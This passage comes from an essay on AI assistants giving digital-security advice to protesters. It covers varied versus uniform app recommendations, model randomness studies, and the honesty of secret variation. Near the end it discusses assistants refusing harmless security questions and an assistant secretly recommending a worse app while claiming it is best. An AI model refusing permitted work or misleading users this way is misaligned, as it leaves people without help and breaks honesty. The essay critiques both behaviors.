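If security advice works the same way, the nurse would learn more by asking one assistant for four different fallbacks than by asking four assistants for one each. But the study didn't test whether security advice stays accurate when a model has to vary it, and a model that can produce only two good fallbacks might add two bad ones. The assistant should also say what each fallback is good for, since a second messenger that needs the internet doesn't help during an internet shutdown.

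The list should also be short. Prakash and colleagues surveyed 114 people who had experienced abuse through technology, and some described the chatbots' responses as "overwhelmingly long". A committee overwhelmed by a long list will probably choose the first app on it. If most committees do that, the movement will again depend on a single fallback, unless the assistant varies the order between users.

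### Suggesting tools at random

Companies could have the assistant suggest different tools to different people. Changing the instructions alone has some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues, who disputed the evidence that models form a "hivemind", tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. One rewording told the model to consider what most models would write and then write something different.

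The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labeling model could classify. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test the answers' quality. An unusual metaphor is harmless, but a messaging app that an assistant recommends because other assistants don't is likely to be a worse one, and its few users may be easy to identify as protesters.

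Models are also poor at choosing at random. Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers to a question and then pick one at random. Two copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, compared with about 2% for truly random choices from full lists. Raising the models' randomness setting lowered agreement only slightly, whether they were choosing at random or trying to match. For a fair draw, a company would have to use an ordinary random number generator, and a committee could use a die.

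Even a perfectly random choice would give members of the same group different advice. If the five organizers each ask an assistant that picks equally among four messengers, the chance that all five get the same one is 1 in 256. An assistant that recommends Signal 80% of the time would still give them conflicting advice two times out of three. They could agree on a messenger in person, but someone would have to notice the conflict first.

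Random advice works much better if only one person in each group asks. The nurse gets one recommendation, her committee adopts it, and another committee's organizer may get a different one. But if each of a group's 25 members has a 5% chance of asking, more than a third of such groups will contain at least two people who asked, and they may get conflicting recommendations. Members of a group can use different VPNs, so random suggestions could create real variety there, provided the list includes different protocols and hosting companies.

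The police could still sample the assistant's answers, but they would learn only which answers it gives and how often. If it picks equally among four fallback apps, an officer can find out the four names but not which one the nurse's committee drew, so he would guess right one time in four. This helps if he has to prepare something for one particular app. It helps much less if he can block all four, especially if they are small apps that few other people would miss.

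A simulated freight market suggests that giving people real information may spread out their choices better than adding artificial variety. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI agents choose among 20 trucking companies. Up to 76% of the first day's requests went to the same company. Neither splitting the agents among GPT, Claude and Gemini nor shuffling the lists of companies had a clear effect on this concentration, but showing the agents how much capacity each company had left cut it by a third.

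The comparison with trucks fits other parts of a movement better than it fits messengers, which don't fill up. For example, an assistant with data on the length of each volunteer lawyer's waiting list could send committees to different lawyers for a reason all the committees would accept.

### Plans that groups write themselves

Writing its own security plan solves the problem of separate chats for a group, because its members make one decision together. An assistant can help by asking the members what they fear, which apps they already have, who owns an old phone and what they will do if a message doesn't arrive.

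People already work out security advice in groups. In *Like Lesbians Walking the Perimeter*, a trans man found a coworker on the dating app Grindr, which outed them to each other, and he worried that his employer would hear of it. He took the problem to a leaderless support group of trans men, who "compared notes" on what each had done. The paper recommends security workshops and help for existing groups like this, though its interviews can't show whether people who get advice in a group are safer afterwards.

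Groups that plan with the same assistant may end up with similar plans even if they describe themselves differently. Ballestero and colleagues gave models the age, gender, job, ethnicity and education of real participants and told the models to answer on those people's behalf. The answers became more varied, but when the models were supposed to differ, they still agreed significantly more often than people did.

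A group can reduce this risk by first making its own choices, based on its habits and contacts, and then asking the assistant to check them for mistakes. The assistant's standard knowledge is useful for this check, which may reveal that the chosen messenger doesn't encrypt group chats or that both VPNs use the same protocol.

This remedy takes at least an evening, and some groups will make bad choices that neither they nor the assistant recognize. An informer at the meeting will learn the whole plan. So will anyone who gets into the account used to check the plan, which is a good reason to leave names, code words and meeting places out of the chat. Still, of the five remedies, this one comes closest to producing agreement within groups and variety between them, and the company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

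### What an assistant owes the person asking

Deliberately varying the advice can set a person's interests against the movement's. Suppose an assistant rates Signal as the best messenger for a student but recommends another app so that the movement doesn't depend on Signal alone. If Signal has a 1% chance of a serious compromise this year and the other app has a 5% chance, the student's risk rises by four percentage points, mostly for the benefit of other people.

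Someone who favors variation could reply that people often accept small burdens for each other's sake, as they do with some vaccinations, and that the student is also harmed if the whole movement can no longer communicate. The best messaging app for one person also depends on what everyone else uses, so an assistant that ignores how its advice affects thousands of other users may not be giving the student the best advice.

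Recommending apps by lottery would put the extra risk mainly on the people who know least about security, even though everyone would have the same chance of drawing the worse app. Experienced activists would ignore a recommendation they thought was poor, while newcomers would follow it.

Honesty is a harder requirement to meet. An assistant that says "I recommend this one" while rating another app higher misleads the student. If two apps really are about equally good, it could truthfully say so and explain that it picked one at random so that groups don't all end up with the same app.

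A student who knows about the draw can ask for the best app instead. Many people would, so an assistant that respects informed choice can create only limited variety. A secret draw would create more variety by taking the decision away from the person who bears the risk.

Secret variation would also make bad advice harder to catch. If assistants normally gave everyone the same answer, a protester could spot a strange one by comparing it with a friend's, but random variation would make a strange answer look normal. If a company had a hidden system for spreading protesters across apps, a government could also order it to misuse that system, for example to split a movement before a march.

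These objections seem to rule out secret variation, because the harm to the student is fairly clear and there is little evidence that variety protects movements. An assistant could still openly choose at random among tools of similar quality. This works better for VPNs and fallbacks, where there may be several good options, than for the main messenger.

### Refusing to answer

An assistant could also refuse to give protesters security advice, and there is a serious case for this. It can't verify who is asking, and someone planning violence may ask the same questions as the nurse. Prakash and colleagues included questions that seemed to come from abusers, such as which spyware works on a particular iPhone. All four chatbots could help such people, and Ruth and Aimee, which were built to protect victims, answered two thirds of these questions. Many of the answers to victims were also flawed,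 so a frightened organizer might be better off with a human trainer.

But many organizers don't have a trainer. Someone the assistant turns away will probably install whatever a friend uses, click on the first search result or ask a worse model. The movement's tools might then vary more, but only by chance, with no agreement inside groups and no check on quality. The police would lose little, since they can still read the published guides.

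Refusals also affect people who mean no harm. Prakash and colleagues' earlier study found that safety guardrails can interfere with answering harmless security questions. If mentioning the police makes a refusal more likely, protesters will learn not to mention them. The assistant will then recommend tools without information about the main threat, and its advice will be as generic as the advice that failed victims of abuse.

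Narrower refusals make more sense. An assistant should withhold secret server addresses, and it should not say that a VPN works in a country if it has no recent information from there. It can still explain what the person needs and who might be able to provide it.
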